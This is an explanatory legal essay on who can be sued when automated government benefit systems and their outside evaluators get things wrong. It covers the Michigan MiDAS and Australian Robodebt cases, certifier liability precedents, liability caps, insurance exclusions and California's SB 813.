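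If a US state runs the programme, she can use section 1983, a federal statute that lets people sue officials who violate their federal rights. She can't use it to get damages from the state itself, and the officials have "qualified immunity" unless they violated clearly established law.

In England, immunity is a smaller obstacle, because since 1947 people have been able to sue government departments for negligence much as they would sue a private employer. But the cleaner must show that the department owed her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards her in particular. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that an official who wrongly refused a man unemployment benefit did not owe him this duty, because Parliament had given him a right of appeal. The cleaner could still sue for misfeasance in public office if an official knew that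 the refusal was unlawful, or didn't care whether it was, and knew that it would probably harm her.

EU law leaves most claims against national agencies to national courts, but adds two of its own. A member state must pay for harm caused directly by a sufficiently serious breach of EU law that gives rights to individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also provides compensation, including for distress, when somebody breaks its rules on personal data. One of these rules restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is such a decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it. A benefits agency whose caseworkers nearly always accept its AI system's recommendations could therefore be breaking the rule, unless national law authorises the practice and provides safeguards.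 The AI Act contains no right to damages, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

### False fraud findings in Michigan

Lawsuits over Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, MiDAS, tested many of the American rules. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began developing it with private contractors in 2011. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains that MiDAS was ordinary software that followed "logic trees". If a claimant failed to return a questionnaire, or ticked certain answers, the program found fraud. The agency then demanded the money back with penalties, and took it from people's wages and tax refunds. The agency switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015.

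Grant Bauserman had collected benefits for about six months after leaving his job. In December 2014 the agency told him that he had committed fraud and owed $19,910. He objected on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it read what he had sent, concluded that he had been entitled to the benefits and returned the money.

Accounts of MiDAS usually give its error rate as 93%. That figure comes from an early batch of rechecked cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that the agency had reviewed 22,427 of them, finding no fraud in 20,965. The completed review, described in the Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered 62,784 cases in which people had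 not appealed, and found a lower rate:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | About 70% |

The investigators may have received different kinds of case, so the table doesn't prove that they halved the error rate. But human review was a poor safeguard, since the agency later reversed nearly half of the findings that had gone through it. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had been overpaid but hadn't meant to cheat. Many of them therefore did owe money, but not for fraud.

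About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Some lost their homes or cars, went bankrupt or could no longer rent a flat because of their credit records. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million, but refunds do not compensate people for losses such as a home.

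### Bauserman against the state

Bauserman and others sued the agency in 2015 for taking their property without due process, meaning proper notice and a chance to be heard. They relied on Michigan's constitution, which has no provision on damages for such a violation. In July 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people can claim damages from the state for violations of its constitution, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. The majority found that ordinary benefit appeals were not an adequate remedy here, because the claimants were challenging how the agency had used MiDAS to take their property.

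The dissenters argued that only the legislature can create a right to damages, and that the majority's test gives lawmakers little guidance on which remedies will suffice. Federal courts are closer to the dissenters' view. The US Supreme Court had just "all but eliminated" new damages claims based directly on the federal Constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022). *Bauserman* therefore helps people in Michigan, but would not help the cleaner against a federal agency.

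It also came too late for most of the people MiDAS had accused. In 2019 the same court had limited the class action to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the State of Michigan (2022). Claimants had only six months to act, and some didn't know they had been accused. Teddy Broe, the other lead claimant, said he hadn't received the agency's notices.

The state settled for $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports a class of about 3,200 people, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The class's lawyer said all members would recover more than they had lost, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event.

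### Cahoo against the contractors

Another group, led by Patti Jo Cahoo, sued in federal court in 2017. The defendants included agency staff and three contractors: FAST Enterprises, which supplied and configured the main software; CSG Government Solutions, which helped manage the project; and SAS. The federal Constitution mainly restrains governments, so the plaintiffs could use section 1983 against a company only if it had acted as part of the state.

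The judge decided that FAST and CSG had worked closely enough with the state to be treated as part of it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) describes how their employees worked alongside state staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. CSG argued that its role was procedural and that the agency had set the rules for finding fraud, but the judge replied that CSG had still worked "hand in hand" with the state to build the system. He also noted that a company does not become part of the state just by working on public contracts.

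Under this reasoning, an evaluator's independence makes its report more trustworthy but also makes the evaluator harder for applicants to sue under section 1983. An evaluator that has its own staff, tools and managers, and takes no part in building the system, is much less "entwined" with the agency than CSG was.

The claimants also had trouble proving that FAST had caused their losses. Witnesses disagreed about whether its employees had helped write the misleading questionnaires and notices. The agency had decided to treat silence as fraud before it began working with FAST. The four remaining claimants didn't remember receiving the notices, although records showed that somebody had looked at Cahoo's online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings. The judge thought a jury should decide whether FAST had caused the losses.

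The case never reached a jury. The judge had refused to let it proceed as a class action, and in June 2023 the Sixth Circuit threw out the claims against two agency supervisors. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) held that the four claimants had been offered several protections before losing any benefits, so the supervisors had violated no clearly established law. The contractors settled in January 2024. They paid the four claimants $180,000, or $45,000 each on average, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Both companies said they would have won at trial, and FAST's side said the claimants had conceded that FAST was not responsible. The case therefore left no final ruling on whether a vendor must compensate people harmed by such a system.

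### Robodebt and the value of a written warning

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used even simpler arithmetic. It took a person's yearly income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose somebody earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits in the second. Averaging gives A$500 for every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden income while they were unemployed. If people couldn't explain the difference, the government declared a debt.

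The government had no legal basis for debts calculated this way. It demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). A class action that claimed the money back and alleged negligence settled for A$112 million in 2021. The court then called the negligence claims "something of a distraction", according to Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*.

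The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, later released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The documents showed that in 2014, before the scheme began, in-house government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging. The proposal that went to Cabinet nevertheless said no new legislation was necessary. With this evidence, the claimants could allege misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

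The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the court approved the deal in June 2026. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the litigation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that roughly 125,000 people are registered, which leaves about A$3,500 for each. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving loss. Others can submit evidence for a larger sum, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness, but the last of these larger payments may not arrive until July 2028.

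The deal settled the misfeasance claim without a trial, so the documents may not have been the only reason the government paid more. But the documents show how an evaluator can help applicants who have no claim against it. If the testing firm tells the head of the benefits agency in writing that the assistant misreads insurance payments, the agency can't later say it didn't know. A published warning in 2015 might have saved the Robodebt claimants from waiting for a Royal Commission.

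### When a vendor shares the state's protection

The cleaner has no contract with the vendor, so she needs some other legal basis for suing it. In the United States, the vendor may also argue that it only did what the government told it to do.

Federal contractors can rely on *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), which protects them for work that the government lawfully authorised and directed. In February 2026 the Supreme Court made this protection less useful in practice. Detainees had sued GEO Group, which ran an immigration detention centre, over forced labour and pay of a dollar a day. According to the Federalist Society, the trial court had found that the immigration agency neither directed nor required these practices. The justices held unanimously that *Yearsley* is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A contractor that loses this argument before trial must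 wait until the case ends to appeal, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). The prospect of a full trial gives contractors more reason to settle.

The other federal defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter because he could not open its escape hatch. A manufacturer of military equipment is protected from liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of dangers that it knew about but the government did not. Courts disagreed in early 2026 about whether this defence covers service contracts, according to *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*.

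Both defences are hard to apply to an open-ended system. If the agency had ordered the vendor to average people's incomes, the vendor could say that it had followed instructions, provided they were lawful. But nobody specified that the assistant should treat an insurance payment as a monthly wage. The lack of a specification makes it hard to evaluate the assistant and hard for the vendor to blame the agency. Even if both defences failed, the cleaner would still need a valid claim, and American courts generally reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss.

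English courts take a similar view of financial loss. English law has no general equivalent of *Yearsley*, although a contractor can rely on a statute that authorised its actions. The product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers death, injury and damage to private property, and it is unclear whether software alone counts as a product.

### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

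The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer remains responsible for faults introduced by updates under its control.

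These rules would help the cleaner less than they seem to. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised damage to mental health, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so she could not claim the loan interest, and discrimination alone does not count as damage. Her depression might qualify, but the vendor would argue that a product is defective only if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and that a wrong benefits recommendation is not a safety problem. No court has decided such a case under the new rules.

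The directive lists the companies that can be liable, including manufacturers, importers and some distributors and online platforms. It does not list evaluators or certifiers.

### Why evaluators rarely answer to strangers

The classic case on false assurance to outsiders is *Ultramares v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. The accountants Touche, Niven certified the accounts of a rubber importer and gave it 32 signed copies to show to lenders and others. The importer was insolvent. Ultramares, which had lent the importer money after seeing the certificate, sued the accountants for negligence.

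Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to allow that claim. He feared that a moment's carelessness would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Lenders could still sue for fraud, and a jury could infer fraud from an audit so poor that the accountants could not genuinely have believed their own certificate.

Many American states now follow a somewhat wider rule, section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. A professional who carelessly gives false information for use in business is liable to a limited group of people whom the professional meant to guide, or knew the client meant to guide. Those people must have relied on the information in the kind of transaction it was meant to influence.

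The English courts reached a similar position in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in an electronics company, then taken it over, and said that the audited accounts showed a profit when they should have shown a loss. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty. The law required the audit so that shareholders as a body could supervise the managers, but Caparo had used it to decide what to buy. For a duty to exist, the harm must be foreseeable, the parties must have a close enough relationship, and the duty must be fair, just and reasonable. The Supreme Court has since explained that judges should start from earlier decisions rather than apply these three requirements afresh to every case.

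The cleaner is in a worse position than Ultramares or Caparo, who had both read the reports they acted on. She had never heard of the testing firm, and was harmed because the agency relied on the firm's report. English law recognises a duty in one similar situation. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), a former employer wrote a careless reference, another company relied on it, and the man it described did not get the job. The House of Lords let him sue his former employer. The cleaner's case differs because the evaluation is about software that will process 200,000 people's applications, whereas the reference was about the claimant himself.

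Section 552 also makes anyone under a public duty to give information liable to the whole class of people the duty is meant to protect. If a law required independent evaluations expressly to protect benefit applicants, the cleaner's lawyer could argue that she belonged to that class. The lawyer would still have to persuade the court that the agency's reliance on the evaluation was enough, and that applying for benefits resembles the business transactions the section was written for.

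### When somebody is physically hurt

People with physical injuries can recover damages more easily. Under section 324A of the Restatement, someone who undertakes work that they should recognise as necessary to protect other people can be liable if they do it carelessly and physical harm results. The client's reliance on the work is enough, even if the injured person did not rely on it.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a federal court in Delaware let people sue the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories after a fire extinguisher it had approved exploded. In England, the Court of Appeal allowed a claim by a passenger injured in a home-built aircraft in *Perrett v Collins* (1998). It held that the inspector who had certified the aircraft as fit to fly owed the passenger a duty of care, although they had no contract.

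These cases matter more to some evaluators of government AI than to others. If an evaluator carelessly approved a Veterans Affairs colonoscopy tool that then missed tumours, a patient could make much the same argument as the passenger. The cleaner could also make that argument about her illness, but a court may well decide that checking a benefits assistant protects people's income, not their health. She could not recover her loan interest under section 324A.

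### Certifiers of ships and breast implants

Even property damage is not always enough to make an inspector liable. Shipowners pay classification societies to inspect their ships and certify that they are seaworthy. In 1986 a surveyor for the Japanese society NKK found cracks in the hull of the *Nicholas H* and first called for permanent repairs. He then let the ship sail with temporary ones, and it sank about a week later. The cargo owners recovered $500,000 from the shipowner, whose liability was limited, and sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million.

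The House of Lords rejected the claim in 1995 by four votes to one. The majority thought a duty of care would upset the way international rules divide losses between shipowners and cargo owners, and would add another layer of insurance. They also worried that societies working for safety at sea would become defensive. Lord Lloyd dissented because the surveyor's carelessness had led directly to physical damage.

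American courts have sometimes held these societies liable when they knew who would use the certificate. In *Otto Candies v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai* (2003), a federal appeal court applied section 552 in favour of a company that had bought a passenger ship after NKK certified it. NKK knew the buyer was waiting for the certificate. In 2012, France's highest court upheld the Italian society RINA's liability for coastal pollution from the oil tanker *Erika*, which had broken up off Brittany.

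After the breast implant scandal, courts within the EU gave different answers on liability under the same product rules. Many women sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), because PIP had gone out of business in 2010. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, claimed €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the rules required.

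The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test implants or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to do everything necessary to find out. The rules existed to protect patients, but that did not automatically give patients a right to sue, which depended on national law.

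Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed Schmitt's claim because nothing had alerted TÜV to the fraud. In another patient's case in 2020, the same court accepted that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in 2015, but the highest court overturned that ruling in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent, partly because it had not properly checked PIP's purchases of silicone.

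The German and French courts disagreed mainly about how suspicious a careful certifier should have been, and less about whether a certifier can owe patients a duty. The testing firm would face the same argument. Its contract lets it see logs, complaints and standing instructions, so it would have more difficulty than TÜV in claiming that it had no warning.

### Whether applicants should be able to sue the evaluator

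One argument for a duty to applicants is deterrence. At present the firm mainly has to fear its client, the agency, which may not want to complain about a report that helped it launch the assistant. The cleaner has no such reason to stay quiet. The other argument is compensation. Someone who has lost her flat should not go uncompensated because the agency is immune and the vendor has a defence.

The usual objection to liability, Cardozo's argument that the evaluator's exposure would have no limit, is less convincing for a well-written evaluation than for a set of company accounts. The testing firm's opinion covers one agency, one version of the system and at most twelve months. About 140,000 eligible people apply in that time, and the agency has all their names, so the class of possible claimants is large but not indeterminate.

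Its size is still a problem. If a fault harms 1,000 people and each loses €3,000 beyond the arrears, the claims come to €3 million, or ten times the firm's €300,000 fee. A firm facing that risk might refuse the work, charge far more or write a report so full of qualifications that the agency learns nothing from it. With so few qualified evaluators, losing even a handful would hurt. (Caps and insurance can reduce the risk to the firm, but a cap in its contract with the agency does not necessarily bind the cleaner.)

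Nobody has measured how strong these effects would be for AI evaluators, and the judges in *Nicholas H* had no measurements for ships either, so the objection about defensive reports should not be decisive by itself. The comparison with PIP is more helpful. The manufacturer in that case had collapsed, leaving the certifier as the only defendant with money for many patients, whereas a benefits agency doesn't go bankrupt. If immunity prevents people from suing the agency, parliament can remove the immunity or pay them through a compensation scheme, without making each of them prove what a careful evaluator would have found.

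Ideally, the agency would compensate people for ordinary mistakes, including those the evaluator innocently missed, and applicants could sue the evaluator directly if it was dishonest or reckless. They could sue a firm that reported tests it never ran or deliberately hid that it had left out difficult files, but not one that tested honestly and missed a rare fault. In most places this would require new legislation, because an applicant who never read the evaluator's report has trouble suing over it, even if it was dishonest. Under such a law, the cleaner would have a good case if she could show that the firm had concealed the missing files on purpose.

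### Public evaluators

If a government body had evaluated the assistant, the cleaner would usually have even less chance of compensation. In 1973 a Boeing 707 caught fire near Paris, killing 124 people, and relatives sued the US government for certifying the aircraft. The Supreme Court rejected the claims in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) because the aviation regulator had chosen to spot-check manufacturers' work instead of inspecting everything, and the Federal Tort Claims Act protects policy choices of that kind. A federal evaluator that decided which of the assistant's files to sample could claim the same protection.

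Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the court allowed a claim by the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that the government had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that its own rules required. Officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory step. A law that requires testing at least 200 eligible people from each group would therefore leave more room for a lawsuit than one that only requires a review of the system. M-25-21 requires an independent review but leaves its quality largely to the reviewer, so a missing review would be easier to challenge than a poor one.

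England's National Audit Office reports to Parliament, and the reasoning in *Caparo* suggests that its reports exist to help Parliament supervise spending, not to protect individual applicants. English courts have also held that a public body does not owe someone a duty of care merely because it had the power to prevent the harm. In the EU, national rules on state liability generally determine whether a public body is liable. But a private firm that evaluates for a government cannot count on sharing the state's immunity. After the ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people, victims sued RINA in Italy. RINA argued that it had certified the ship on Panama's behalf. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that this did not make RINA immune from the suit if the Italian court found that its technical checks had not involved the use of public powers.

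## Recovering losses from the evaluator

The benefits agency has a much better chance than the cleaner of getting a claim to court, because only the agency has a contract with the testing firm. It may still recover very little. An Australian government department that received a flawed review of its automated penalty system in 2025 got back less than a quarter of the fee.

### A review with invented references

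Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework uses a mostly automated IT system to penalise jobseekers who miss appointments or break other conditions of their benefit. In the last quarter of 2024, about 195,000 people had their payments suspended, according to Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025). In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, to check whether the system worked as intended and whether its code followed the law. The contract was worth about A$440,000.

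Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that did not exist. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors as AI "hallucinations", according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations include examples that a journalist sent it in August. Two of these were works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither was real. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, add that the report contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

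In a letter released by Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte explained what had happened. The client had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code. Just before finishing, Deloitte's staff also used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and complete the citations. They checked the output and corrected some errors, but missed others.

The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract price. It argued that this payment was for a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had admitted breaking its policy on telling clients about AI use. Deloitte repaid the money and issued a corrected report, saying the findings had not changed. In October, Deloitte (2025) apologised for not following its review procedures. The department published further corrections in February 2026.

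The refund returned part of the price but did not cover the weeks that officials spent on the errors, or any harm to jobseekers if the review missed a fault in the system. Nobody has shown that it did. But a fault in the code is harder to find than a false reference, which anyone can look up, so a missed fault might stay hidden for years and cost far more than A$97,587.

### Proving that the evaluator was careless

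To win damages, the benefits agency would have to show that the testing firm fell below the standard it owed, that this caused a loss, and how large the loss was. In England, the law adds a promise of reasonable care and skill to a contract for services. A judge asks what a competent member of the same profession would have done. For accountants, the judge can find much of the answer in written auditing standards.

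AI evaluators have little that is comparable. Business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and complained that it lacked standards for audits and auditors, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill discussed below. The groups were opposing a bill on AI auditors, so they had a reason to stress the gap, but NTIA also concluded in 2024 that independent audits would need such criteria.

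A firm's own commitments can help set the standard by which its work is judged. In 1989 a US appeal court upheld a verdict against the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, which had helped a client choose a computer system that worked badly. The court held the firm to a professional standard partly because the firm's own guidelines had adopted one. An evaluator can also disclaim such standards, as Deloitte did when it wrote in its Statement of Assurance that its work was advisory and did not follow Australia's auditing and assurance standards. A client who accepts such wording gives up the clearest measure of whether the work was good enough.

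Professional standards could require evaluators to draw samples at random, disclose every file they leave out, report margins of error and have a named person check any text written by AI. They would also protect honest evaluators. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market would stop careless competitors from undercutting those who do the work properly. But a weak standard could give a careless firm a defence, because the firm could show that it met every requirement. Until good standards exist, the agency should put the test plan in the contract, so that a judge can compare what the firm did with what it promised.

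### How scope decides the claim

In a 1996 case on property valuations, the English judge Lord Hoffmann imagined a climber who asks a doctor about his knee. The doctor carelessly says it is fine, and the climber goes up the mountain and is hurt in an accident unrelated to his knee. He would not have gone if he had known the truth, but the doctor is not liable for the injury because his job was to assess the knee, not the dangers of climbing.

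The UK Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to an auditor in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021). Grant Thornton had wrongly told a mortgage lender that it could use an accounting method that made certain financial contracts look less risky in its accounts. The lender bought more of these contracts, then lost over £30 million getting out of them when the mistake was discovered. The court held the auditor liable because its advice was meant to help the lender decide whether it could afford the contracts' risk. The lender could recover only half its loss because its own managers had also been careless.

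A clear scope helps the benefits agency when the fault falls within it. The agency can cite the line of the scope that asked for a sample from a full year's applications, because the firm left out files with one-off insurance payments without saying so. The agency would probably lose if the scope had excluded unusual income, or if it used the assistant on renewals, which the scope does exclude. A vague request to "review the assistant for fairness and accuracy" would leave both sides arguing about what the firm had agreed to do.

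### Whether a correct report would have changed anything

The agency must also show that it would probably have acted on a correct report. The firm's lawyers will look for earlier warnings that the agency ignored. British police chiefs, who reversed their fix for biased face searches within a month, would struggle to argue that another warning would have changed their decision. The benefits agency has a better case, because its rules require it to answer each finding in writing and to switch the assistant off after a bad monthly sample.

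Sometimes the outcome also depends on what a third party would have done. If the agency would have asked the vendor to repair the fault, and there was a 60% chance of a repair before launch, an English court could award 60% of the loss. But if the agency would have refused to launch without a repair, the vendor's likely response matters much less.

The agency's own carelessness can reduce the award too. AWA, an Australian electronics company, lost about A$50 million on foreign exchange deals in the 1980s. Its auditors had noticed weak controls but did not properly warn the board. An appeal court held the auditors liable in 1995, but cut the damages by a third because AWA had managed the trading badly.

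### Counting the loss

The agency's loss is often smaller than the harm to the people affected. Suppose the insurance-payment fault leads the agency to refuse 1,000 eligible people, and it later pays each of them €5,400 in arrears. That €5.4 million is not a loss to the agency, because it already owed the money. If the agency rechecks 60,000 refusals at 20 minutes each, it can claim the cost of those 20,000 hours, which is €800,000 at €40 an hour.

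The applicants' other losses, again at €3,000 each, come to €3 million. If the law requires the agency to compensate them, it can try to recover that sum from the firm. If the agency pays out of goodwill, the firm will argue that the payment was the agency's choice. If the agency is immune and pays nothing, it has no loss to recover from the firm, and the applicants bear the losses themselves.

### Terms to settle before the work begins

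The testing firm should promise to follow the test plan with reasonable care, disclose every departure from the plan and say where it used AI. It should not promise that the assistant has no serious faults, because no affordable number of tests could establish that. Professional insurance also often excludes guarantees of a result, so if the firm broke that promise, the agency might have a claim against a firm that cannot pay.

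The firm will want a liability cap, often equal to its fee. In England, a business can limit its liability for financial loss caused by its negligence only if the term is reasonable, and it cannot limit liability for death or injury. Some countries set caps by law. German auditors of listed companies owe at most €16 million for ordinary negligence, with no limit for gross negligence or intent. Deloitte's letters to the Australian government carried a notice that a statutory scheme limited its liability. In return for the cap, such schemes require professionals to carry insurance or hold enough assets.

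The cap should not apply if the firm hides a conflict of interest, or reports something that it knows is false or doesn't care is true. The contract should give examples, such as reporting a test that the firm never ran. Otherwise the two sides will argue about whether a mistake was reckless or careless. An invented citation that nobody checked could be either, depending on what the staff knew about their tool.

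An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. The evaluator should indemnify the agency against claims from applicants, but only for the share caused by the evaluator's own fault. The evaluator may ask for an indemnity in return, in case applicants sue it over honest work. A US federal agency usually cannot give an open-ended indemnity, because federal law bars officials from promising money that Congress has not provided.

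The firm must also keep its working papers for as long as anyone can sue. In England, the time limit for suing for breach of contract is normally six years, so the benefits agency's five-year retention period for logs would be too short there. Keeping both the papers and the logs for seven years would leave some margin.

### False claims to the US government

If an American evaluator lies to a federal agency, a contractual cap is unlikely to limit its liability under the False Claims Act. Under the Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not ordinary carelessness. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could naturally influence the decision to pay.

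If a firm charges $400,000 for tests it never ran and its report is worthless, the government could recover $1.2 million plus penalties under the False Claims Act. A firm that falsely certified its independence could face a similar claim. The Act also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money, so a tester who saw colleagues invent results would have a financial reason to report them. However, a federal judge in Florida held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2024. The Act would not help an agency whose evaluator ran a poor test in good faith.

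### What insurers will cover

A firm with few assets can pay a large claim only if it has insurance. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry "appropriate" liability insurance unless the member state assumes their liability or does the assessment itself. It does not set an amount. The rule would not apply to the benefits assistant, which needs no notified body, so the agency has to require insurance in its contract.

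That became harder in 2026. In January the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. One of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (Carrier Management, 2026). By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co defended the standard wording in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* as a step towards defining and pricing the risk.

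These exclusions apply to general liability policies, whereas an evaluator mostly needs errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial loss from bad professional work. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, notes that such policies may still cover some AI losses. The greater danger is the "absolute" exclusion that Lathrop GPM describes, which removes all cover if AI use or development is involved. An evaluator whose policy contains that wording might have no cover for its main business. The benefits agency should therefore read the exclusions as well as the amount on the certificate. It should also require the evaluator to keep the policy for several years after the report, because professional policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the work took place.

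In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that cover losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Such a policy might suit the vendor or the agency, but it doesn't cover an evaluator's liability for a careless report.

### When a cap makes careful testing unprofitable

In another hypothetical evaluation, the fee is $400,000. Extra testing would cost the evaluator $300,000 and reduce the chance of missing a $20 million defect from 20% to 5%.

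| | Basic testing | Extra testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the extra tests | $0 | $300,000 |
| Chance of missing the defect | 20% | 5% |
| Expected loss from the defect | $4 million | $1 million |
| Evaluator's expected liability, capped at $400,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Evaluator's expected liability, capped at $2 million | $400,000 | $100,000 |

The extra tests are an excellent investment overall, because they prevent $3 million of expected loss for $300,000. But with the lower cap they save the evaluator only $60,000, so it loses $240,000 by running them. For a cap of *C*, the evaluator saves 0.15 × *C*. That exceeds $300,000 only if

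*C* > $300,000 / 0.15 = $2 million

The cap would have to be more than five times the fee before care paid for itself.

This simple model leaves out reputation. If a missed defect would also cost the evaluator more than $1.6 million in future profit, the evaluator would gain from running the extra tests even with the $400,000 cap. Reputation is the strongest incentive where clients hear about failures, which is another reason to publish evaluations.

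The model also assumes that the evaluator can pay. A firm with $1 million and no insurance cannot lose more than $1 million, so a cap above that amount gives it no further reason to be careful. If it has insurance and pays only the first $100,000 of a claim, the extra tests save it just $15,000, unless the insurer charges careless firms more.

Courts also make mistakes. If an agency with a good claim wins only half the time, the cap must exceed $4 million. If courts often hold careful evaluators liable for defects nobody could have found, firms will pay for pointless tests.

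The simplest solution is for the agency to specify the extra tests and pay the $300,000 itself. The firm then has little to gain from skipping them unless it lies about having run them, and its liability for lying is uncapped. For the testing firm in the benefits example, a reasonable opening position would be a liability cap of €3 million, or ten times its fee, with insurance for the same amount. If no insurer will offer that at a sensible price, the agency would do better to accept a lower cap and spend more on tests and the second team.

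### Legal protection for vendors that pass a review

Some proposals would protect the vendor after a favourable outside review. California's SB 813 was originally a strong version of this idea. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI products. If a certified product injured somebody or damaged their property, the certificate would have been a defence against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. Fathom, which favours a market of competing reviewers, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of those reviewers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025).

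A group of academics and other AI experts supported the bill because AI changes too fast for ordinary regulators, and independent experts could keep standards up to date. Legal protection would also give vendors a reason to volunteer for review. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the voluntary approach, but warned lawmakers against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify compliance.

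The committee's analysts objected that the shield would weaken the incentive to be careful. They imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The analysts also feared that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, pointed out that a company could already tell a court that it had followed good standards.

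The bill's author first weakened the shield to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The version that became law in September 2026 contains no shield. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", but nobody has to hire one. According to the text on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Fathom (2026) reported that the governor released a roadmap in November for carrying out the state's new AI laws.

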